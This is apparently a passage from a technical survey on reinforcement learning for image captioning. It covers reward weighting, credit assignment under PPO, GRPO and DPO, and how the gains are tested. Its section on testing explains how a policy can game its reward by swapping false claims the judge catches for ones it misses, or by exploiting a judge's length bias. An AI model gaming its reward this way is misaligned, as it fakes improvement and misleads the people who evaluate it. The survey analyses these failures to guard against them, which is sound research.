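However, a constraint on the average allows some very inaccurate texts as long as others make up for them. With a target of 0.80, the mixture of the cautious and bold captioners would beat the middle one. A gate is therefore better when every text has to meet the standard, and a constraint when only overall accuracy matters. The constraint also relies on a well-calibrated judge. If the judge accepts too many false claims, the captioner will appear to meet its target while missing it.

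### Changing the balance during training

The $\lambda$ in a constraint is a weight that changes in response to the results, but a designer can also plan changes to the weights in advance. In its first pass through the data, one captioning method from 2026 gives a weight of 0.4 each to a check for invented objects and to a term that favours the reference's wording where it differs from the captioner's. In the second pass, the object check's weight drops to 0.1 and the other term's rises to 0.7. The aim is to remove obvious inventions before working on finer errors. *SAW* (2026) also adapts the weights to the stage of training, for language models with several rewards.

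The order of the goals could matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy still produces. If the first stage rewards precision alone and the captioner stops mentioning cups, a later recall reward will rarely have a mention of a cup to reinforce. Starting with recall risks teaching the captioner to guess, but the later precision reward could then reinforce the correct guesses and discourage the wrong ones. This suggests that a schedule should begin with a substantial reward for detail and never reduce it to zero.

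### Choosing the balance after training

All these methods fix the balance before anyone uses the model. MOCHa's captions changed steadily with the weight $\alpha$, but every value of $\alpha$ needed its own training run. This takes a lot of compute if a newspaper, a hospital and a blind user all want different captions from the same system.

A technique from 2023 called *rewarded soups* needs only one run per reward. Two copies of the same starting model are enough for this problem: one trains on fidelity and the other on descriptiveness. The user then averages their parameters,

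$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fid}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{desc}},$$

and picks the $\lambda$ that gives the best balance. Trying another value takes no further training. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated models would normally produce nonsense, but copies that share a starting point and have not moved far from it can often be averaged without losing fluency.

The averaged model may not behave like a compromise between the two goals, and the two models being averaged may be poor because each trained on only one goal. It would probably be safer to average two models that trained on both goals with different reward weights, such as 80 per cent on precision for one and 80 per cent on recall for the other. The range of choices would be narrower, but the models at both ends would be usable.

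Alternatively, the model can take the desired balance as an input, as in the controllable radiology system. This needs only one training run, and the model learns to write at each setting directly, whereas with parameter averaging the settings in between are not trained and may not work. But training has to cover the whole range of settings, and adding a third goal later means training again.

The scale of the scores also matters. For the four captions, a weighted sum of raw precision and recall favours the most detailed caption at every precision weight up to 0.91 and the most accurate one above that. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.9 would therefore not change which caption is favoured. Standardising the scores first would move the switching point to 0.5.

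## Turning one score into updates for each part of a text

The reward is usually one number for the whole text, regardless of how it combines fidelity and descriptiveness. But a generator writes one token at a time, so a 400-token caption takes 400 choices, and training has to turn that number into an update for each choice.

### The same push for every word

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum. For one sampled text, the REINFORCE update is therefore

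$$(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Every word in a caption has the same multiplier, $r - b$. Training therefore makes each word more probable at its point in the text if the caption scores above the baseline, even if the word is false, and less probable if the caption scores below it, even if the word is true.

The changes still differ in size. Suppose the model is choosing between two words and training adjusts their scores directly. A step that lowers one word's probability from 50 to 47.5 per cent would lower it by only 0.002 percentage points if the word had started at 99 per cent. Most of the effect therefore falls on words that had plausible alternatives, such as "grey" or "wooden", and very little on words largely determined by grammar.

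### PPO and the limit on each step

REINFORCE makes one update from each batch of texts and then needs new ones, which is wasteful when scoring a caption means checking dozens of claims. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to make several updates from the same batch. The danger is that repeated updates move the policy too far on the evidence of a few texts. PPO therefore compares each word's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the text,

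$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})},$$

and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the word's advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. MOCHa used $\epsilon = 0.2$, so if a word's probability starts at 10 per cent, the objective stops rewarding increases above 12 per cent when the advantage is positive and decreases below 8 per cent when it is negative. Larger changes require new texts. If an update moves the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum ensures that the objective still fully rewards moving it back.

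PPO usually also trains a *value model*, which predicts the rewards still to come from an unfinished text. In the simplest version, a word's advantage is any reward that arrives with it plus the change in this prediction. If the value model predicts a final score of 0.88 before the word "phone" and 0.84 after it, "phone" gets an advantage of −0.04 and the correct words before it are unaffected. A perfect value model would therefore be enough to locate the mistake, but training a real one involves the same problem of working out from whole-text scores which words lower the score.

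Ben-Kish and colleagues tested how much the algorithm matters by training BLIP-Large on the MOCHa reward with REINFORCE in place of PPO:

| Training | CIDEr | Named objects that are invented (%) | Contradiction probability | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 138.4 | 2.3 | 0.244 | 0.679 |
| REINFORCE | 127.6 | 2.5 | 0.212 | 0.664 |
| PPO | 139.6 | 2.1 | 0.206 | 0.682 |

REINFORCE reduced contradictions almost as much as PPO did, but CIDEr fell by about 11 points and slightly more of the objects were invented. Ben-Kish and colleagues attribute this to instability during training. REINFORCE raised the average reward without the KL term from 0.596 to 0.620, compared with 0.635 under PPO. This gain came from reducing contradictions, while similarity to the references fell, so the choice of algorithm affected the balance between the goals as well as the size of the gain.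 These results come from only one captioner, and the difference in invented objects is small enough to be chance.

### GRPO and four captions

GRPO dates from 2024, and most of the newer captioning systems use it. It keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value model, and takes the advantage from a comparison with other texts for the same input. For a group of $G$ texts, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the objective as the average of

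$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of text $i$. The advantage $A_i$ has no subscript for the word because it is the same for the whole text. As Lambert notes, the usual version of GRPO also puts the KL penalty in this objective rather than in the reward.

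Suppose the policy writes the three captions of the cat and a fourth, "A grey cat asleep on a table", which makes four correct claims. These are the advantages if the reward is F1 and if it is precision:

| Caption | Words | F1 | Advantage from F1 | Precision | Advantage from precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 5 | 0.33 | −1.46 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Fourth caption | 7 | 0.57 | −0.39 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
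| Detailed | 16 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Embellished | 18 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 | −1.73 |

The F1 scores have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

Dividing by $|y_i|$ is meant to give long and short texts equal influence, but it also makes the update for each word depend on the text's length. A five-word caption with an advantage of −1.46 gets −0.29 per word, while a 50-word caption with the same advantage gets only −0.03. This favours long texts among the bad ones and short texts among the good ones. *OR Else* (2026) describes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that removes a bias towards longer responses. The direction of the bias probably depends on the task, since a model that usually fails has mostly bad texts to learn from, which favours length.

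### One mistake, eighteen words to blame

Under precision, the phone is the only mistake in the group, but all 18 words of the embellished caption get an advantage of −1.73. The detailed caption starts with the same 13 words and contributes only +0.58, so the net advantage for "wooden" and "laptop" is −1.15, ignoring the division by length. "Grey" appears in three of the captions and gets −0.58. In the vague caption, "cat" comes directly after "A" and gets +0.58. This group therefore teaches the captioner to leave out the adjectives, although all of them were correct. Dividing by length changes the numbers, but "cat" still becomes more likely relative to "grey".

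Larger samples only partly solve this. If a correct word is equally common in captions with and without mistakes, its credit and blame cancel out on average. But "grey" is more common in captions with mistakes, because the captions that start with details are the ones that go on to mention a phone. Starting with "grey" therefore lowers the expected precision until the captioner stops inventing phones, and by then it might rarely write "grey".

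Under F1, the incorrect mention of a phone again gets the same +0.82 as the correct words, because the claims around it raise the caption's score. In both cases, the score measures the caption as a whole fairly but is a poor guide to which words should change.

### Rewards for sentences and parts of sentences

One remedy is to give each part of the text its own reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for long answers to questions that came with relevant passages. Annotators marked three kinds of fault at three different scales:

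- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material, in parts of sentences divided at commas and semicolons
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, in whole sentences
- missing information, in the whole answer

They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The models for relevance and factuality give +1 to a part without a fault and −1 to a part with one, and the completeness model gives one score at the end. If part $j$ for reward model $k$ ends at word $T_j^k$, the reward at word $t$ is

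$$r_t = \sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

The usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

In their example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer wrongly states that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. An overall score of −0.35 would discourage both sentences. With separate rewards, each sentence gets +0.3 for relevance, but the first gets −0.5 for factuality and the second gets +0.5. PPO credits each word only with rewards given at or after that word, so the penalty for the false first sentence doesn't count against the true second one.

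The cleanest evidence for this idea comes from a different task in the same paper, training GPT-2 to avoid toxic language. One version received a single toxicity score for the finished text, while the other received the change in that score after each sentence. These changes add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so both versions had the same goal and only the placement of the reward differed. Over three runs, average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores, which also kept the text more fluent.

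The same approach could work for F1 over claims. The embellished caption's score would reach 0.89 at the mention of the cup, then fall by 0.05 at the mention of the phone. This should take little extra work, because a claim-level judge already produces a verdict on each claim.

For long answers, the effect of where rewards are applied in the text is harder to isolate. Wu and colleagues compared their three rewards with one reward model trained on people's overall preferences, so the kind of feedback changed as well as where it was applied. As measured by the factuality model, 74.9 per cent of the starting model's sentences had no factual error, compared with 78.1 per cent after training with the overall reward and 81.6 per cent with the separate ones. When people compared the answers for completeness, they preferred those from the separate rewards in 19.5 per cent of cases and those from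 the overall reward in 9.5 per cent, with the rest tied.

Summing the rewards for each sentence also changes the goal. A correct sentence adds as much reward as a false one subtracts, so adding a sentence raises the expected total if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. Averaging over sentences would set a stricter threshold. The relevance reward has the same form but applies to much smaller parts of the text.

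Removing one reward at a time had large effects. The scores below come from the reward models themselves:

| Rewards | Relevant parts (%) | Sentences without factual errors (%) | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.18 | 78 |
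| No completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.12 | 94 |

The model copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance reward. Removing the factuality reward made it answer directly, ignore the passages and make up more information. Removing the completeness reward did less harm than removing either of the others, perhaps because the reward for each correct sentence already encouraged detail.

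Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average answer length from 75 to 110 and the completeness score from −0.23 to 0.24. Unexpectedly, the share of sentences without factual errors also rose, from 76 to 86 per cent, because the extra material came from the supplied passages. The trade-off was therefore between detail and relevance, not detail and fidelity. A captioning model has no such text to copy, and T5-large, the model used here, is far weaker than current systems, so the exact balance is mostly of historical interest.

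### Rewarding different parts of a caption differently

Hu and colleagues divided long captions into quarters and found that most contradictions were in the middle and that the captions became more generic towards the end. Captions from much stronger models also became more generic. The generic share was 13 percentage points higher in the last quarter than in the first for GPT-5.5, and 12 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

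Their training method, PAGER, has a reward term for each problem. It starts from a list of claims taken from a detailed human reference. Claims about visual details have a weight of 2, interactions 1.5, and objects and general context 1. The reward is the sum of four terms:

- **Coverage:** the weighted share of reference claims that the caption supports, minus half the weighted share that it contradicts. Claims it leaves out count as zero.
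- **Middle:** 0.3 times the weighted share of reference claims that are visual details or interactions and that the caption states correctly in its second or third quarter.
- **End:** a deduction of 0.2 times the share of generic sentences in the last quarter.
- **Length:** a deduction of $0.05\log(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of characters over a budget of 512 plus 100 for each reference claim.

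The coverage term is lenient. A correct claim earns twice what a contradiction costs, so a guess about something in the reference pays if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. For a detail in the middle, the bonus lowers this to 28 per cent. One might therefore expect the middle term to increase errors there, but the opposite happened when Hu and colleagues removed parts of the reward. In per cent of sentences, the results were:

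| Reward | Contradicted, middle half | Supported, last quarter | Contradicted, last quarter | Generic, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.2 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 41.2 |
| Full reward | 35.4 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 32.9 |
| No middle term | 41.5 | 41.8 | 24.1 | 34.1 |
| No end term | 36.1 | 37.4 | 24.8 | 37.8 |
| No length term | 36.7 | 40.8 | 25.2 | 34.0 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 37.8 | 42.1 | 24.4 | 33.5 |

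Without the middle term, almost all the improvement in the middle disappeared. This may be because the bonus widens the gap between getting a detail right and getting it wrong from 1.5 to 1.8 times the claim's weight. GRPO learns from differences between captions, so the wider gap could matter more than the lower threshold for guessing.

In the last row, a single grade for how well the caption satisfied the list of claims produced about two thirds of the improvement in the middle and about nine tenths of the gain in supported sentences at the end. Most of PAGER's benefit may therefore come from a good list of claims, with position adding less.

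PAGER also gives every word in a caption the same advantage, because it adds its four terms into one score and trains with GRPO. An error in the third quarter of the caption still lowers the probability of a correct first sentence. The position terms help only by changing which of the eight captions sampled for each image score higher.

The gains carried over to larger models. Averaged over three short training runs per model, contradictions in the last quarter fell from 29.3 to 21.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter captioner and from 28.8 to 21.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. On DCScore, however, the main 4B model rose only from 50.7 to 52.6 on one set of images, while a version of CapRL with the same starting model scored 55.2. Five volunteers ranked captions of 100 images without knowing their source, and put PAGER first in 78 per cent of cases and CapRL in 18 per cent. The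 volunteers included friends of the researchers, so this evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

### Learning from pairs instead

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts with a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$ for the same input, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

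where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, with less force once the two are well separated. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

The credit problem remains, since each step pushes up the probability of every word in the preferred text and pushes down the probability of every word in the rejected text. The updates cancel for any opening words the two texts share, so a pair that differs only in the phone would isolate the mistake almost perfectly, but independently sampled captions are rarely that similar. The loss also ignores how much the texts differ in quality, and it can decrease even if the preferred text becomes *less* probable, as long as the rejected text's probability drops faster.

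The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a program picks them from the four captions of the cat by CHAIR score. The vague, fourth and detailed captions name no invented objects, so they tie and form no pairs with one another. The embellished caption, which is the longest, loses in all three remaining pairs. No pair trains the model to prefer a detailed caption to a vague one.

This happens more generally when the winner of each pair is chosen for accuracy alone, because a longer text has more chances to contain a mistake. When the shorter text wins, the model learns to stop where that text ends. Stopping early is one of the few behaviours reinforced consistently across thousands of pairs. Matching the lengths within each pair, as in the DPO baseline for long answers, removes most of this signal. Choosing the winner by F1 would favour the detailed caption over the other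 three.

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, tested the simple version, which they call CHAIR-DPO. Two models from the LLaVA family each wrote two answers to prompts about images. An object detector listed what was in each image, and the answer with the lower share of invented objects won. Compagnoni and colleagues discarded ties, which removed nearly 90 per cent of the pairs and left 70,000 for one model and 77,000 for the other. The test was AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with hand-labelled objects, where coverage is the share of those objects that an answer mentions:

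| Model | $\beta$ | Named objects that are invented (%) | Answers with an invented object (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Untrained | 7.6 | 35.0 | 51.7 |
| | 0.5 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 48.7 |
| | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Untrained | 8.1 | 38.4 | 53.2 |
| | 0.5 | 3.4 | 17.1 | 50.7 |
| | 0.2 | 2.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 |

The share of invented objects fell by at least half in every case, and coverage fell by 2.5 to 5.1 points. For LLaVA-1.5, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2 removed a few more errors but reduced coverage by another 2.1 points.

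One example shows both effects. LLaVA-1.5's description of a woman painting a wall included two other people and a chair that weren't there. After training, the model left these out and added her glasses, but it also dropped a couch that Compagnoni and colleagues did not mark as invented. The description shrank from five sentences to three.

The loss of coverage is still far smaller than the 50-point drop in recall when Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP with PPO on the same measure of precision. The models and tests differ, but part of the reason is probably that DPO learns only from texts the starting model wrote. If none of those texts mentions only a single safe object, no pair can directly reward doing so. With PPO, captions can get shorter in each round, and the next round then rewards the shortest of them.

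Preference training doesn't have to reduce coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues also list results for MFPO, a variant of DPO that adds preferences about images, along with terms meant to keep the model's output grounded in the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MFPO lowered the share of invented objects from 7.6 to 4.1 per cent and raised coverage from 51.7 to 55.7 per cent.

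## Testing whether the gains are real

Compagnoni and colleagues used an object detector to choose the training pairs for CHAIR-DPO, but tested the resulting model against objects that people had labelled. This separation matters because a policy can raise its training score without improving.

Suppose a captioner makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the judge used to compute its reward misses one false claim in five. The judge accepts the 80 true claims and 4 false ones, so measured precision is 84 per cent. If training removes the 16 false claims that the judge catches, measured precision rises to 100 per cent and true precision rises from 80 to 95 per cent. But the captioner could instead replace those 16 claims with false ones of the kind the judge misses, which would also raise measured precision to 100 per cent but leave true precision at 80 per cent.

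A model can earn the same reward by improving its text or by exploiting the judge's blind spots. A second judge with different blind spots could tell the difference, and so could a person looking at the picture. But they would miss omitted details if they checked only the claims that remain, so a test also needs to measure descriptiveness.

### OpenCHAIR as a separate test

Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR to test for invented objects beyond CHAIR's 80 types. It works like this:

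1. The language model Llama 2 rewrites COCO captions with different objects. The rewritten captions that contain rare objects serve as examples for another version of Llama 2, which writes 5,000 new captions.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL makes a picture from each new caption. People then remove faulty pairs, about 3 per cent of the total.
3. The captioner being tested describes each picture, and a program picks out the concrete objects it names.
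4. For each object, Llama 2 reads the caption behind the picture and answers whether an image with that caption contains the object.

The score is the share of "no" answers among the "yes" and "no" answers. Llama 2 answers "unsure" for fewer than 2 per cent of objects, and the score leaves these out. The pictures cover about 2,400 types of object. The test makes finer distinctions than CHAIR, which groups geese and ducks together as birds and so accepts "duck" for a picture of a goose.

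To check both measures, Ben-Kish and colleagues looked at several hundred objects named by each of four captioners and decided by hand whether each was in the picture. These are the counts for BLIP-2:

| Measure | Object | Flagged as invented | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCHAIR | Absent | 54 | 0 |
| | Present | 42 | 332 |
| CHAIR | Absent | 5 | 4 |
| | Present | 3 | 416 |

They compared the measures by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of absent objects that a measure flags and the share of present objects that it accepts. Their summary gives 0.945 for OpenCHAIR and 0.844 for CHAIR on BLIP-2, but the counts above give 0.944 and 0.774. The published figures match the counts for BLIP-Large, so the two columns were probably swapped. OpenCHAIR scores higher either way, but CHAIR's result for BLIP-2 depends on only nine absent objects.

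OpenCHAIR scored higher than CHAIR on balanced accuracy but lower on ordinary accuracy, where CHAIR judged about 98 per cent of the objects correctly and OpenCHAIR about 90 per cent. However, a program that never flagged anything would also have been right 98 per cent of the time, because so few of the objects were invented. Balanced accuracy is the fairer comparison in such cases, but it doesn't show how many of a measure's flags are false.

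Of the 96 objects that OpenCHAIR flagged as hallucinations in BLIP-2's captions, 42 were in the picture. This can happen because an image generator adds things that its prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt is "a cat on a table" and the generator adds a cup, OpenCHAIR can count a caption's correct mention of the cup as a hallucination. It therefore put the share of invented objects in this sample at 22 per cent, but the true figure was 13 per cent.

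### How much MOCHa improved

MOCHa's reward came from an entailment model and BERTScore, so OpenCHAIR uses a different judge as well as different pictures. All four captioners improved on it:

| Captioner | Invented objects (%) | Gain in points | Gain on error-prone images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Base | 17.6 → 16.4 | 1.2 | 10 |
| BLIP-Large | 19.2 → 18.3 | 0.9 | 7 |
| BLIP-2 | 17.0 → 16.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
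| GIT-Base | 24.7 → 22.9 | 1.8 | 13 |

The error-prone images, about half of the total, are those for which OpenCHAIR found an invented object before or after training. Ben-Kish and colleagues use them to argue that including easy images hides most of the improvement.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. Every invented object is in the error-prone half of the images by definition, so leaving out the other half should roughly double the gain. For BLIP-Large, that would give a gain of about 2 points, rather than the 7 shown. The overall gains are safer to rely on, though BLIP-2's is small enough to be due to chance.

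All four captioners still improved when the much smaller Llama 3 8B replaced Llama 2 70B as the judge. Their error rates fell by 3 to 17 per cent of their original values, compared with 4 to 17 per cent under Llama 2 70B. But the main results, also judged by Llama 2 70B, work out to reductions of only 2 to 7 per cent, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

TLC-A, a method that avoids naming COCO objects when the captioner isn't confident, beat MOCHa on CHAIR but made no difference to either BLIP-Large or BLIP-2 on OpenCHAIR. Its improvement apparently didn't extend beyond the objects it was designed to handle.

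A separate test can have the same weakness as the reward. Among the versions of BLIP-Large trained with parts of MOCHa removed, the one without a KL penalty had the best OpenCHAIR score but the vaguest captions. Its share of invented objects was 24.1 per cent, compared with 25.9 for the full method and 27.0 for the untrained model. (The untrained model's figure is 19.2 in the main results.) OpenCHAIR measures only precision, so it favours vague captions, as CHAIR does.

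### Reporting fidelity and descriptiveness together

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, proposed two measures for long captions. For *factuality*, GPT-4o splits a caption into claims and checks each against the image and a human reference. The score is the share of claims it accepts. For *coverage*, a language model uses only the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about the image. The set has 19,899 questions for 400 images, and people removed or rewrote the poor ones and supplied the answers.

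Measuring both factuality and coverage gives a very different picture from measuring either alone. Idefics2-8B had the highest factuality of the eight models compared, 85.2 per cent, but its captions contained answers to only 13.4 per cent of the questions used to measure coverage. GPT-4V scored 78.6 per cent for factuality and 52.6 per cent for coverage.

A method can also raise coverage while lowering factuality. VCD, which changes how a model chooses its words and is meant to reduce hallucination, raised coverage on LLaVA-1.5 from 34.3 to 39.3 per cent but lowered factuality from 52.8 to 44.6.

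Lee and colleagues tested the factuality measure by deliberately damaging human captions. They added an object that wasn't in the picture, changed attributes such as colour or material, or changed relations, so that a feather flying above a cat flew below it. They then scored the captions with several measures, including CLIPScore, which compares a caption directly with the image:

| Caption | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Factuality |
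|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 81.3 | 62.8 |
| Object added | 4.8 | 81.0 | 52.3 |
| Attributes changed | 6.2 | 80.9 | 60.9 |
| Relations changed | 6.7 | 81.4 | 51.9 |

CIDEr and CLIPScore both gave higher scores to the captions with false relations than to the originals. The factuality measure scored the originals highest, but changing attributes barely lowered its scores, and it rejected more than a third of the claims in captions that people had written carefully. Lee and colleagues attribute the human captions' low score to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images. The measure is therefore better for comparing captioners than for estimating how many of their claims are false.

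People also judged which of two models' captions was more factual for a set of images. The correlation with their choices was 0.70 for the new measure, 0.68 for FActScore, which uses only the reference, and 0.63 for FaithScore, which uses only the image. The advantage over FActScore is small, and it applies only to factuality.

DeCapBench, which Ye and colleagues released with FEEDQUILL, uses detailed human captions from the same collection, ImageInWords. Its measure, DCScore, had a correlation of 0.66 with expert ratings, compared with 0.42 for the next best measure and 0.05 for CIDEr. Replacing the detailed reference captions with short COCO-style ones lowered DCScore's correlation to 0.55. DeCapBench's ranking of 13 models had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on public votes.

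These results are good, but the description of the expert ratings gives the number of annotators as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder. DCScore merges precision and recall into one number, so a study that uses it should also report the two separately.

Newer tests are designed to work without reference captions. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an image generator draws a picture from the caption, and a judge model answers questions about the picture. If the caption leaves out a laptop in the original image, the generated picture will probably lack one and the judge will get the question about the laptop wrong.

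If a caption mentioned a phone that wasn't in the original image, the phone would appear in the generated image too, but the questions come from the original, so probably none would be about it. CapRL's reward has the same gap. The question writer, image generator, main judge and highest-scoring captioner also all belong to the Qwen family. The paper acknowledges that agreement with human judgement still needs a separate check.

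### What human votes can and can't confirm

In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), graduate students made 6,522 comparisons of whole captions written by 14 models and by people between October 2024 and February 2025. They had instructions to judge both precision and informativeness, penalize hallucinations strictly, and mark down the longer of two similar captions if it was noticeably too long.

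Cheng and colleagues then measured how often automatic methods made the same choice as the annotators, and how well the resulting rankings of models matched the human one:

| Method | Same choice (%) | Same choice, closest models (%) | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.3 | 62.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 55.7 | 0.93 |
| Always choose the longer caption | 58.5 | 52.1 | 0.71 |
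| METEOR | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.79 |
| CIDEr | 38.4 | 38.7 | −0.28 |

GPT-4o agreed with people only about four percentage points more often than a rule based on length alone, but it ranked the models far better. Most of its mistakes on single captions seem to be random, so they average out over hundreds of comparisons, while a preference for length always favours the same models.

GRPO compares captions that a single policy generates for the same image. These are usually even more alike than captions from two closely matched models, so a judge that ranks fully trained captioning models well can still give a poor reward. Its random errors make training noisier, and the policy can learn to exploit any consistent bias.

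CapArena-Auto, the automatic version, has GPT-4o compare captions of 600 images with those of three fixed models, using a human reference as a guide. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking. That agreement may not hold with another judge or set-up, which may partly explain why two groups got opposite CapArena results for CapRL.

Human ratings can show which text people prefer, and separate ratings for accuracy and completeness can also show whether a captioner won by removing errors or by adding detail. To test the captioner of the same name, *MetaCaptioner* (2025) had eight annotators rate captions of 250 images separately for factual accuracy and completeness, without knowing which of five systems had written them. *VELA* (2025) aims to automatically match people's separate judgements of descriptiveness, relevance and fluency.

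### Judges shared between training and testing

The main studies differ in how far their tests are from their rewards:

| Study | Reward | Main tests | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Kish and colleagues (MOCHa) | Entailment model and BERTScore | CHAIR, OpenCHAIR and CIDEr, as well as the reward's own scores | Hand check of OpenCHAIR's decisions |
| Ye and colleagues (FEEDQUILL) | Claims checked by open models, and number of claims | Claims checked by GPT-4o, CHAIR and general visual tests | Expert ratings used to validate DCScore |
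| Chen and colleagues (long answers) | VeriScore, and preferences of Llama 3.1 8B | VeriScore, and preferences of GPT-4o | None |
| Tang and colleagues (CCCaption) | Questions and claim checks, with Qwen judges | Questions, claim checks, and CapArena with a Qwen judge | Only CapArena's original validation |

MOCHa's tests differ most from its training reward. They use different measures as well as different models, although nearly all of them still compare text with text. FEEDQUILL's main test uses a different judge from its reward but the same claim-by-claim procedure. Its large reduction in CHAIR errors is useful additional evidence because CHAIR uses a different procedure.

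In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues used different models for training and testing. During training, Llama 3.3 70B extracted and checked the claims. For the final results, they used the original VeriScore program, which has its own specially trained models for both steps. They also changed the judge of overall quality from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one model.

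The gains could still depend on quirks of VeriScore, because the versions used for training and final testing follow the same steps. If both reject an obscure but true fact, the training reward discourages the model from including it, and the final test counts its removal as an improvement. Both versions can also give credit for repeated claims. The GPT-4o comparisons are a useful check against irrelevant facts, but they don't establish whether the claims are true.

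Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they did no human validation because of the cost. At the $4 per answer they cite as an estimate, people could check 100 answers from each of two models for about $800, a small sum for a project that used 32 GPUs just to check claims during training. Longer answers would cost more, but even a small sample could show whether precision had really risen by 23 points.

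CCCaption has the most overlap between training and evaluation. Two of its three tests closely resemble its two rewards, and in the third, Qwen3-VL-32B judges a captioner built from Qwen3-VL-2B. The shared model family could inflate CCCaption's score, because *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging images and text tend to give higher scores to their own outputs. If that bias extends to related models, it would also raise the starting model's score, so CCCaption's five-point gain over its starting model is more trustworthy than its win over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

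Human ratings can overturn an automatic result altogether, as they did when readers preferred the summaries with the lowest ROUGE scores.

### Judges that prefer longer texts

Length is a particular danger because it affects both fidelity and descriptiveness. A judge may be right to score a longer caption higher, since it usually covers more, but the scores are misleading if the judge also rewards padding.

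Recent studies disagree about how common length bias is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of general requests, and found a length bias below 0.011 in each. It concludes that the problem has shrunk considerably over the past two generations of models, but notes that the result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring the bias.

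*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding separately from useful detail. One set of pairs matched answers with expanded versions of themselves, and the other matched complete answers with truncated ones. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama favoured the expanded answers, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, at −0.04. All five judges usually preferred the complete answers to the truncated ones, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00.

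Those tests used text alone. *MM-JudgeBias* tested judges that also see images, using answers with the same meaning but different lengths. It found that the judges favoured wordier answers, and that this bias was even stronger than the effect of answer order. Low bias in text-only tests is therefore weak evidence that a caption judge is unbiased.

Even a small bias can matter in training. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good captions 51 per cent of the time. In a test of 600 pairs, chance typically moves the result by about 2 points, so the 1-point bias would go unnoticed. Over 100,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by less than 0.2 points, and the preference for length becomes a steady training signal. The policy can then write longer captions, which the same judge will score as improvements.

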